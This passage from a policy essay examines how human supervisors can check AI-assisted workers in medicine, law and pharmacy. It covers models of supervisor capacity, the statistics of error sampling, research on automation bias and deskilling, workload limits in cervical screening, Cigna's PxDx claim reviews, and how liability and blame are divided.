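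The IG experiment supports Autor's view that AI helps people who already have some foundation in the field. A nurse practitioner diagnosing a rash is more like the marketing specialists, while a receptionist doing so would be more like the technologists. But in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without AI, and found that the benefit depended on how well people could get useful answers from the AI and check them, rather than on what they knew beforehand. The results may differ because these participants were learning rather than producing finished work, but the study suggests that a credential is an imperfect guide to who can use AI safely.

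Olga Pirog, who used to run AI at IG, told Harvard Business Review that if companies hire only experts to edit what AI produces, beginners will have no way to become experts. Licensed professions would then eventually have fewer competent supervisors.

### What better models would change

These studies all tested AI that is now old. The Penda studies used GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly because it was fast, and the trial used a version from May 2025. The IG experiment dates from 2024, and the published accounts don't name the model. The lung ultrasound study took place in 2023 and used a small image-recognition system trained on about 20,000 pictures. Models have improved greatly since then, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their own result as a benchmark for its time.

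A better model helps most directly when the worker doesn't have to decide what to do with its answer. If new software dates pregnancies more accurately, patients get a more accurate date as long as someone moves the probe properly. At Penda, more accurate advice alone would have changed much less. Assuming officers were as likely to follow good advice as bad, they fully followed good advice in about 18% of the red-warning cases (0.918 × 0.195). If all the advice had been correct, this would have risen only to 19.5%. If officers had fully followed the same advice twice as often, it would have risen to about 36%.

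A better model might also persuade more officers by giving fewer unnecessary warnings and better explanations, and one that drafted the notes and plan itself would leave them less to correct. The gap at IG could shrink for a similar reason, and Candelon and Bojinov expect it to move as AI improves. If the AI's first draft were already as good as a web analyst's article, a technologist could match the web analysts by submitting it unchanged. The technologist and whoever had to approve the draft would still need a way to tell when it was that good.

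## How many AI-assisted workers one supervisor can check

Economists have a formula for how many workers one expert can support. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) describes firms in which workers solve the common problems and pass the harder ones up to a specialist. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a version of this model in which a worker solves a share F of her cases alone and asks the expert about the rest. Each question takes the expert a fraction h of the time the worker spends on one case, so the expert can support 1/(h(1 − F)) workers.

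Suppose a paralegal spends 18 minutes on each case and solves 90% of cases alone, and a solicitor needs 10 minutes to answer each question. Then h is 10/18, and the solicitor can support 1/(10/18 × 0.1), or 18 paralegals. If the paralegals solved 95% alone, they would ask half as many questions, and the solicitor could support 36.

Even in theory, AI doesn't always increase the number of workers one supervisor can check. Ide and Talamàs consider AI agents that can handle whole cases as well as give advice, and they count these agents as workers. If the agents are as capable as people who used to be experts, every human who remains an expert supports more workers than before. If the agents are only as capable as an ordinary worker, the best experts support fewer, because they supervise software that needs more help than their human staff did. AI that only gives advice, like Penda's, could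 let experts support more people, since workers would consult the software before asking the expert.

The model assumes that workers know when they are stuck, and that a worker who can't solve a problem produces nothing until someone helps her. But a nurse practitioner who misdiagnoses a rash still produces a diagnosis, so the formula counts the case as solved. If an AI tool halves the number of questions she asks, the formula doubles the number of nurse practitioners a doctor can support, whether the tool answered the missing questions correctly or only made her too confident to ask them.

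### An invented supervisor's day

In a hypothetical case, a supervisor has 360 minutes a day, and each worker handles 20 cases a day and escalates 10% of them. If each escalation takes the supervisor 10 minutes, each worker needs 20 minutes of the supervisor's time, so the supervisor can cover 18 workers. Finding errors that nobody noticed also takes time, so a supervisor who has to look for them can cover fewer.

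If the supervisor also reads 10% of the remaining cases, at five minutes each, each worker takes up another nine minutes of the supervisor's day, and the supervisor can cover only 12 workers. An AI tool then doubles each worker's caseload and halves the escalation rate. Each worker still asks two questions a day but finishes 38 other cases instead of 18, so the 10% sample takes 19 minutes per worker.

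| | Questions only | Questions and a 10% sample | The same, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per worker | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Questions per worker | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Files read per worker | 0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Supervisor's minutes per worker | 20 | 29 | 39 |
| Workers one supervisor can cover | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| Cases those workers handle | 360 | 240 | 360 |

With AI, the supervisor oversees three fewer workers than before but 50% more cases. The employer still gains from the tool, as long as it accepts having fewer workers per supervisor.

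An employer who kept all 12 workers would get 480 cases a day. Answering questions would take 240 of the supervisor's minutes, leaving her time to read 24 of 456 files, about 5%. She might not notice any change, because she would answer as many questions as before and read slightly more files. With 18 workers, she would spend the whole day on questions and read no files.

These numbers depend heavily on how long a file takes to read. If AI produced clear notes that took two and a half minutes to read, the supervisor could go back to 12 workers. If it produced long notes that took ten minutes to check properly, she could cover only six.

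### What a clean sample proves

A supervisor who reads only a few of a worker's files is likely to miss occasional serious errors. Suppose 2% of a worker's files contain one. A supervisor who reads 20 files at random has only a 33% chance of finding any error (1 − 0.98²⁰), and needs to read 149 for a 95% chance. Before AI, the supervisor in the example reads 1.8 files a day from each worker, so she would need 83 working days to read 149 of one worker's files.

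She could find a fault in a shared tool much sooner. If the software causes the same kind of error in 2% of each worker's files, she can pool the samples from all 12 workers and check 149 files in about seven working days. If she kept a separate record for each worker, she might miss the pattern, because each one would seem to have made one or two unrelated mistakes.

If a supervisor checks n files and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. That figure approximates the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the error rate at which all n files would be clean only 5% of the time. A hundred clean files therefore rule out an error rate above about 3%, and 500 rule out a rate above about 0.6%. In Utah's acne pilot, even if the first 100 patients all received correct prescriptions, the true error rate could still be 3%.

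The calculation works only for a random sample. The sample should include work that nobody escalated, as the SRA tells solicitors. A supervisor who read only the cases that software flags, such as those with Penda's red warnings, would learn little about the error rate in the rest.

It also assumes that the supervisor recognises every error she reads. If she recognises only 60%, she needs 249 files instead of 149, and 100 clean files rule out only an error rate above about 5%. Gill (2012), in a comment to a federal advisory committee on laboratories, described a laboratory that rechecked 200,000 cervical smears in three months, about 3,000 per screener, and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. In an FDA presentation, *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, Faison (2012) reports that 7.3% of smears in one trial were abnormal. At that rate, a screener who missed one abnormal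 smear in ten would have more than 20 misses among 3,000 smears she passed as normal. It is unlikely that half the staff missed none, so the people rechecking the smears probably missed some too.

An employer can measure what share of errors a supervisor catches by slipping files with known errors into her sample. If she catches 30 out of 50, her rate is 60%, so if she found six errors in this month's real files, those files probably contained about ten. Without this test, the employer can't tell from a low error count alone whether the workers are accurate or the supervisor is missing their errors.

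### Wrong advice that looks right

AI can also make errors harder to recognise. A nurse who is unsure may write "eczema?" and leave half the form blank, so the doctor reading it can see the doubt. An AI tool can turn the same visit into a complete, confidently worded note. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent writing makes people trust wrong answers more, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

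Researchers have more evidence on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. An experienced supervisor would therefore probably catch more errors than her staff, but she could still miss many. The suggestions were wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary work.

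Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI's answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

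Doctors who received only sound AI advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so their scores on the cases with errors probably fell by about twice as much. The trial shows that wrong advice leads to lower scores than right advice, but because every doctor had access to AI, it does not show whether doctors do worse with a partly unreliable tool than with no tool.

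In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each on their own. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

Doctors resisted bad advice far more often when they thought the AI's sources didn't support it. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so doctors who already doubted their own answers may have been readier to see support for the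 AI's. Still, a supervisor reading a nurse's note that cites a guideline for the diagnosis is in much the same position. She needs to open the guideline and check whether it applies to the patient, which takes longer than noticing the citation.

These doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so this result suggests that asking supervisors to form their own view first, though a common-sense safeguard, won't be enough.

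Other studies found much less harm. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 0.6% of observations after using AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 pathology assessments, or about 7%.

These percentages look reassuring partly because they include all the cases in which the AI was right. By the same measure, Chanda and colleagues' doctors did harm in only 3% of decisions (23 of 736). But when the AI was wrong and a doctor had been right, the doctor gave up the right answer 35% of the time. The 3% figure is a better guide to how patients will fare overall, but the 35% figure matters more for choosing a supervisor, whose main job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

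Time pressure may make those mistakes more serious. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time limits didn't make the pathologists accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their estimates were further from the truth. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If a supervisor can approve a file with one click but has to write a paragraph to send it back, she will probably send back too few.

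### Using the same tool to do the work and check it

A busy supervisor may be tempted to have AI do the checking. Suppose a tool gives wrong answers in 50 out of 1,000 cases and the nurse using it accepts 40 of them. A doctor who reads all 1,000 files and recognises 70% of the accepted errors would catch 28. A doctor who pastes each note into the same tool and accepts its answer might catch none, yet the clinic's records would still show that a doctor had reviewed every case.

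In Ide and Talamàs's model, a firm never uses AI as both worker and expert, because the second copy can solve only the problems that the first has already solved. Real software is less predictable, and the same tool may find an error when asked to criticise a diagnosis instead of making one, so a second pass can be useful. But a clinic that wants to count this second pass as supervision should first test it on cases that the tool gets wrong.

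Ide and Talamàs also assume that anyone who knows more than the AI knows everything it does. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead lets people and AI know different things, so that together they can solve problems neither could solve alone. This better describes a good supervisor. The software may know far more about rare skin diseases, but the doctor may know that half the patients with this rash work at the same factory. She adds the most as a checker when she looks for what the tool couldn't have known, which she can't find by only asking it again.

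### Whether supervisors lose their skill

A supervisor who works with AI every day might gradually become worse at judging cases without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel in late 2021. The centres used the software on some days and switched it off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

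Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of patients examined without it afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had learned to work without the software. They also still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it. If AI caused the fall, regular practice without AI wasn't enough to prevent it.

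But something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre España (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. The doctors may have found fewer growths because they were busier.

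A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after stopping. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.76 to 1.12, makes a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely. However, the two studies measured different things, and the Norwegian figures leave out polyps under 5 mm. The Polish doctors may mostly have missed small polyps, since they found as many advanced adenomas as before.

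The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before AI and 39.5% with it. After allowing for differences between the doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found that the group did no better once it stopped using AI than it had at the start. If this happens in other kinds of work, a nurse with five years of excellent AI-assisted results may not have learned to do the work alone, and so may not be ready to supervise anyone.

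The evidence for loss of skill is therefore mixed, and neither study tested people who check others' work. A cautious employer could have supervisors handle some cases themselves without AI and compare the results from year to year. This would take time from supervision, so each supervisor could cover fewer workers.

### How cervical screening laboratories limit workload

American laboratories already limit how much checking one person may do. A cytotechnologist examines cervical smears under a microscope and passes any with suspicious cells to a pathologist. Most smears are normal, so the job is much like reading hundreds of files to find the one that is wrong.

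Under section 493.1274 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, or examine 100 in less than an eight-hour workday. The limit applies to a person's total across all the laboratories where she works. The laboratory's technical supervisor must also set an individual limit for each screener, based on her performance, and reassess it at least every six months. Roberson (2012), in another comment to the advisory committee, quotes the regulation's statement that 100 is an "absolute maximum" and not a target.

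Laboratories must also recheck at least 10% of the smears that screeners call negative. Screeners pass suspicious smears to a pathologist, so this recheck covers cases that nobody escalated. A screener who calls 75 smears negative each day would have about 900 rechecked in six months. If the recheckers were good at finding errors and found none, her error rate would almost certainly be below about 0.33%. Six months is therefore a sensible interval for reassessing her limit. One-person laboratories are exempt because they have nobody else to do the rechecking.

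Rechecking uses up part of the checker's day. The FDA tells laboratories to count each rechecked slide towards the limit of 100, and the Wadsworth Center (2016), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed state standards that also counted rechecked slides towards the checker's own limit. Under such a rule, a supervisor can't take on unlimited rechecking after a full day of screening. Most supervision rules for doctors and lawyers set no such limit on checking, however busy the supervisor is.

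### Counting slides after machines arrived

Regulators had to reconsider what counts as one slide when machines began preselecting parts of it for review. Hologic's ThinPrep system picks out 22 small areas for the cytotechnologist to examine, and she goes through the whole slide only if any of them look abnormal. This is similar to an AI tool that makes most cases quick but leaves some that need as much attention as before.

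The original labelling allowed a screener to check up to 200 slides a day with this machine. Faison explains that the limit came from a trial at four laboratories. The researchers multiplied a fast screener's hourly pace by eight, without allowing for breaks. They had left out data from screeners whose accuracy fell. The labelling counted each slide as one, whether the screener looked at 22 areas or the whole slide.

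That was reasonable only if few slides needed a full review, and in the trial 22% did. Faison starts from the manual limit of 100 slides in 480 minutes, or 4.8 minutes each, and works out that examining the preselected areas took about 1.35 minutes per slide. A slide that also needed a full review therefore took 6.15 minutes. If half of a laboratory's 200 slides needed both, the day's work would take 750 minutes, or twelve and a half hours.

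The same times also fit a separate trial of a competing machine, BD's FocalPoint, where 31% of slides needed a full review and the maximum was 170 slides a day.

The FDA replaced the single count with a weighted one. A slide counts as half if the screener examines only the preselected areas, one if she does a full review, and one and a half if she does both. The weighted total may not exceed 100. The FDA approved the new labelling for ThinPrep in September 2010, according to the device database beudamed.

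| Share of slides that need a full review | Original limit | Slides that fit into 480 minutes | Limit under the FDA's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 200 | About 200 | 138 |
| 42% | 200 | 142 | 108 |
| 50% | 200 | 128 | 100 |

The FDA chose deliberately cautious weights that a laboratory could add up easily. Examining the preselected areas takes less than a third as long as an ordinary review but counts as half of one, which leaves some spare time.

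Roberson objects that the limit of 100 predates automated screening and asks for more flexibility to adopt new technology. The weights already provide some flexibility, because a laboratory with few abnormal slides can screen well over 100 a day. The laboratory can screen fewer on days when the machine saves little time.

The recount didn't make laboratories follow the rest of the rules. The FDA complained in the same notice that technical supervisors weren't setting the individual limits the law required. Some laboratories had apparently applied only the single national limit, which is easy to remember.

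Newer software can improve accuracy as well as speed. Innolitics' copy of the FDA's 2024 decision, *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*, describes a 1,994-slide trial of an AI system that shows the screener a gallery of the most suspicious cells. Screening with the system detected 81.5% of serious abnormalities, versus 74.0% with ordinary microscope review, but also raised slightly more false alarms. Not every regulator allows higher workloads as a result. Draft New York standards from the Wadsworth Center (2026) would limit screeners to 80 cervical slides a day, or 100 if they also examine other kinds.

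A regulator could write a similar limit for people who supervise AI-assisted workers. In the invented example, answering a question takes as long as reading two files, so a question could count as one point and a file as half a point. If the limit were 36 points a day, one supervisor could cover nine workers with AI, who would use about 35 points. Twelve would use about 47, so the employer would need another supervisor. The rule would also have to require a 10% sample of files, because otherwise the employer could keep all 12 workers and have the supervisor read fewer files.

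Setting the points for clinic visits would be harder than it was for smears. The FDA could use trials that had timed screeners and measured their accuracy. Slides are also much alike, while a clinic visit might be for a sore throat or the first sign of leukaemia. And a second screener sees the same slide as the first, but a doctor usually has to judge a visit from a note that the AI may have written.

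## Who answers when delegated work goes wrong

Suppose the nurse practitioner misdiagnosed the rash. The AI tool ranked pityriasis rosea, a harmless condition that usually clears up by itself, first and syphilis third. She agreed with its first choice and gave the patient a cream for the itching. He had syphilis, which a blood test would have found, and six months later it had spread to his eyes and damaged his sight.

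He could sue the nurse, the doctor who supervises her from another town, the clinic group that employs her, or the company that makes the tool. He could also complain to the boards that license the nurse and the doctor. A board can restrict or revoke a licence even if nobody was hurt, but it won't award him damages.

### Suing the nurse and her supervisor

To win against the nurse, the patient has to show that a reasonably careful nurse practitioner would have ordered the blood test, and that treatment would then have saved his sight. The tool's log could help him, since it shows that syphilis was on her list. She can't defend herself just by saying that she followed the software. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only within the scope of their licence and requires them to review the records it creates.

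Asking for help can protect a worker. In the English case of Wilsher, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, then asked a senior colleague to check the X-ray. The colleague missed the mistake. In 1986 the Court of Appeal found the senior doctor negligent but not the junior doctor, because the junior had asked for help. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial over what had caused the baby's blindness. The nurse had no doubts about the rash, so she asked nobody. A court is unlikely to treat consulting an AI tool as asking a senior colleague.

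The patient could also sue the doctor for negligent supervision. He would have to show that her supervision fell short and that proper supervision would have protected him. The second part is difficult to prove. If proper supervision meant reading one chart in ten at random, she would have had only a 10% chance of reading his. Courts in both countries normally ask whether care would more likely than not have prevented the harm, so a doctor who read no charts might owe this patient nothing. He would have a better case if careful doctors normally tell nurses to refer long-lasting rashes like his.

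Some American states compensate patients who lost a chance of a better outcome, even if the chance was below 50%. The House of Lords refused to do this in Gregg v Scott in 2005, so an English patient would find it especially hard to sue over charts that a supervisor failed to sample. Professional discipline may be the only way to hold that supervisor responsible.

### Suing the employer and the toolmaker

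Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for negligence its staff commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Paterick (2024), in *What Is the Medical and Legal Risk of Physicians Supervising Advanced Practice*, warns that American supervising physicians can be in the same position. The patient must show that the nurse was negligent, that she was acting within the scope of her job, and that the doctor could control what she did. Having trained and supervised the nurse carefully is not a defense for the doctor.

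This fits a doctor who owns the practice better than it fits the distant doctor, who doesn't employ the nurse. A court would have to decide whether the distant doctor had the right to control how the nurse treated patients. The supervision agreement may well give her that right, even if she has never used it. She could then be liable for the nurse's mistake even though the patient can't prove that better supervision would have prevented it.

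In England, vicarious liability falls mainly on employers, and supervising a colleague does not make a doctor the colleague's employer. No English law requires a nurse practitioner to have a supervising doctor. If a nurse practitioner's negligence harms an NHS patient in general practice, a state-backed indemnity scheme normally pays the damages. A doctor who agreed to supervise the nurse could still have to answer to the General Medical Council.

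The claim against the toolmaker is the hardest to predict. One wrong suggestion doesn't prove that the tool was defective, especially when the right answer was third on its list. The company would also argue that it gave advice to a trained professional who made the decision herself. American drug companies often succeed with a similar argument, that they had to warn only the doctor, not the patient. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is doubtful whether this covers software that a clinic uses online. If it doesn't, the patient has to prove that the company was negligent, and the company will hold most of the evidence.

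### When a supervisor can really be accountable

The threat of a lawsuit or a lost licence can make a supervisor more careful only if she is able to do something about the work. Four conditions have to hold:

- **Knowledge:** she understands the task and knows what the worker is doing.
- **Time:** she has enough of it to review the work.
- **Power:** she can stop the work, or refuse to supervise it.
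- **Consequences:** she loses something if she fails to use the other three.

A doctor who has the first three but faces no consequences can leave the charts unread at no risk to herself. Penalizing a doctor who lacks those three holds her responsible for mistakes she couldn't have prevented.

A teaching case in the North Carolina Medical Board's *Lessons from NCMB's Disciplinary Committee* shows how a supervisor can have authority over work they know little about. A physician assistant with ten years' experience opened her own clinic, and a doctor she had met at a professional meeting agreed to supervise her off-site. A year later, she began injecting Botox and dermal fillers after learning how at a two-day workshop. Her supervisor had never been trained in these injections or given them to a patient. The two were supposed to meet every month for the first six months, but she could document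 only one meeting in 13 months.

The doctor could easily have stopped the injections by threatening to resign, because North Carolina doesn't let a physician assistant practise without a supervising physician. But he didn't know enough about the injections to judge whether he should.

The board holds that doctors shouldn't supervise a procedure they couldn't competently perform themselves, and that a supervisee's scope of practice must never exceed the supervisor's. AI will make this rule harder to keep. If a tool lets a nurse diagnose rare skin diseases that her supervisor wouldn't recognise, the rule forbids the arrangement, however good the tool is. The rule has a sound basis, because a doctor who can't recognise a disease can't easily tell when the tool is wrong. But keeping it means a supervised nurse could never use AI to work beyond what her supervisor already knows.

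### Doctors who rent out their licences

Some doctors are paid to be supervisors or "collaborating physicians" in name only. In another teaching case, the North Carolina Medical Board describes a doctor who earned $2,000 a month as medical director of a spa offering laser facials and injections. He heard nothing for four months, until a client complained of facial burns and he learned that the spa had listed him as the supervising physician for all four of its nurse practitioners and physician assistants. He had never agreed to supervise anyone, and when asked what he did for the money, he said he wasn't really sure.

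The board warns doctors that a job like this may mean agreeing to "rent the use of" their licence. Ten such contracts would pay $240,000 a year for no work.

The board doesn't report any punishment for either doctor, and it says the series covers problems that don't often lead to public action. Some supervisors do face consequences. Anika Moore, a doctor living in Massachusetts, was fined $25,000 over her supervision of a nurse practitioner in California. MDedge, a news site for doctors, reports that Moore wasn't paid for the role and had only skimmed the agreement, though she said she was available to answer questions for two years. She never reviewed any patient records, according to the urgent care journal JUCM, and she believed the nurse was working alongside other physicians.

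After a patient died following intravenous treatment at a Texas spa, the Texas Medical Board (2023) found that Michael Gallagher, an anaesthesiologist, had failed to supervise the unlicensed person who gave the treatment. The board immediately barred him from supervising anyone or delegating any medical act. He had visited the spa only three times and set no protocols, according to the Texas Undergraduate Law Journal. In August 2024 the board publicly reprimanded him, as Irving Weekly's *Dallas Doctor Publicly Reprimanded, License Restricted After Patient Death* reported. The 2024 order still provides for him to direct several anaesthetics at once, but he must document each case under Medicare's rules for medical direction.

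Sometimes the board punishes the person who lacked supervision. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Consent Order* (2026) concerns a physician assistant whose supervisor was his son, a doctor practising in Vermont. The son provided no meaningful oversight, particularly of the care of patients taking opioids. Even if he had been diligent, he might have found it hard to tell his father to stop prescribing. The father acknowledged unprofessional conduct.

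### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A doctor can also sign off on software's output with little or no review. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to review claims. Software compared each treatment with the patient's diagnosis, and if the two didn't match Cigna's list, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took 10 seconds.

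Another doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. At five minutes each, they would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. However conscientious she was, she could not have met the time condition unless Cigna had hired many more doctors.

Cigna (2023) called the reports inaccurate and said PxDx was simple matching software, not AI or an algorithm. It used the system for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients had received them. In a fuller reply, Cigna said that it automatically paid 94% of the claims in the system, that its medical directors reviewed those that didn't match, and that they had no incentive to deny them. Neither reply gives the time doctors spent on a claim. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna also said a physician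 reviewed each mismatched claim individually and received no more than 50 at a time. Both sides describe batches of claims but disagree about whether anyone examined them.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, as California law requires. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected this argument for the time being. The judge wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, couldn't even oversee the algorithm. He had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did. He also ruled that three of the six patients couldn't challenge PxDx, because they didn't rebut Cigna's evidence that it hadn't used the system on their claims.

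By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages in the case, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the trial was set for 30 November 2027. Patients have brought a similar case in Connecticut. Since July 2026 Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial made on medical grounds and exercise independent judgement. The law sets no minimum time for each review, so an insurer could still give its doctors too many claims to review properly.

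### Blaming the nearest human

The Cigna doctors' names were on the denial letters, but other people had designed the system. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for an accident often falls on the human nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the person absorbs blame and protects the system's reputation.

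One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of how much was left, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Early news reports blamed human error, but the clogged pipe that workers were trying to fix when the accident began had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

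Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she argues that investigators and journalists paid too little attention to the people who had designed the control room and neglected the maintenance. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and how people described them, so it doesn't establish how often courts or licensing boards misplace blame in the same way.

The clinic's nurse works most closely with the AI tool, but a supervision law can shift the blame to a doctor who is less involved. That doctor would be in much the same position as the operators if the clinics had chosen the tool, concealed its error rate and given her no time to read charts. The spa's medical director was not in that position, because he could have asked what duties he was being paid to perform.

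### Employers set the ratio

Many supervisors have some control over the work but not enough. Suppose the clinic group has twelve nurses and two supervising doctors, and saves $250,000 a year in salary by dismissing one of the doctors. If each nurse makes one serious mistake every two years, the remaining doctor has to answer for six a year instead of three. The group may have to pay damages for the mistakes, but insurance will probably cover much of the cost, and only the doctor can lose a medical licence.

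Lesaca (2026), a psychiatrist who has signed many supervision agreements, calls the doctor's position "responsibility without authorship" in *The shifting meaning of supervision in modern health care*. Lesaca thinks vague arrangements suit institutions because they spread responsibility and keep patients moving through the system. This is one doctor's opinion, but it is consistent with the institutions' incentives.

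American medical boards usually license doctors and not the companies that employ them, so they have little direct power over staffing. English regulators have more power over it. The Care Quality Commission requires the healthcare providers it registers to employ enough suitably qualified staff, and the SRA can fine law firms as well as solicitors. After Mazur, a solicitor remains responsible for litigation she delegates, but the SRA can still ask whether her firm gave her enough time to supervise it.

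### Dividing fault in a pharmacy

American pharmacy boards license the pharmacy as well as the pharmacist, so they can discipline both. Each pharmacy normally has a pharmacist-in-charge, whose licence can be at risk because of what the staff do. In Sternberg v. California State Board of Pharmacy, an appeal court upheld discipline against a pharmacist after an employee he supervised stole large amounts of a dangerous drug, according to Pharmacy Times' *Tip of the Week*.

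The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) writes a model act for pharmacy boards that makes the owner and the pharmacist-in-charge jointly responsible for following the rules. NABP also developed a decision tree to help boards work out whether one or both are at fault. The tree follows an approach called "just culture", which means looking for causes in the workplace before punishing an individual. A committee approved the tree in March 2026, according to NABP's *Report of the Committee on Law Enforcement/Legislation*.

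NABP's *Board of Pharmacy Decision Tree* (2026) has one set of questions for the pharmacist and another for the owner. Both ask whether the person broke the rules deliberately, hid the violation, consciously took a substantial risk, or had done something similar before. The rest differ:

| Pharmacist-in-charge | Owner |
|---|---|
| Did the workplace contribute significantly to the violation? | Did the pharmacy break state rules on working conditions? |
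| Could a reasonably prudent pharmacist have done the same? | Did it use prohibited quotas, performance metrics or measured waiting times? |
| Had an employer or board already intervened over a similar violation? | |

A board's response can range from no action or a warning to revoking the licence, and it can also refer deliberate violations to the police. If a pharmacist missed an error because the owner made her check 60 prescriptions an hour, the board could treat the quota as mitigating and investigate the owner.

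Neither set of questions covers how many technicians the pharmacist was supervising, though a board could count this as part of the working environment. The questions about the owner's working conditions depend on state law. If a state hasn't prohibited quotas, a board can't find that the owner used a prohibited one, so it would have to show that the owner consciously took a substantial risk.

### Whether shared responsibility leaves nobody responsible

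A rule that makes one named supervisor responsible is at least clear. A serious objection to sharing responsibility among several people is that they can blame each other. The owner may say that the supervisor should have objected, the supervisor may say that the owner set the workload, and both may blame the software.

It is a weaker objection to giving each party different duties. Iowa Legislature (2025) rules list the duties of the pharmacist-in-charge, including training and supervising technicians, separately from those that the owner and staff pharmacists share. California also protects the pharmacist's role from the owner. According to the California Legislature's *Pharmacist-in-charge* (2019), a summary of a bill, an owner who undermines the pharmacist's efforts to follow pharmacy law commits a misdemeanour. A clinic could divide duties in a similar way, according to what each party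 controls:

| Party | What it controls | What it could answer for after the missed syphilis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic group | Staffing, time for supervision, choice of AI tool | Giving the doctor too little time to read charts |
| Doctor | The nurse's permitted tasks, which charts to read | Setting no limits, or not using the time she had |
| Nurse | The examination, the diagnosis, whether to ask for help | Not ordering the blood test |
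| Toolmaker | Testing, warnings and updates | Selling a tool that it knew often missed syphilis |

The doctor couldn't blame the group's staffing if it had given her ten hours a week to read charts and she read none, but the group couldn't blame her for unread charts if it had given her no time. Blame is harder to assign when she knows she has too little time and says nothing. One solution is to require her to object in writing, and to make the group either change the workload or accept responsibility for keeping it. Doctors would need protection from dismissal, or few would object.

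Dividing the blame need not delay the patient's compensation. If several parties are legally liable for the same injury, an English court can generally let the patient collect the full amount from any one of them, and they can argue about their shares afterwards. Many American states limit this rule, so a patient there might have to collect a separate share from each party.

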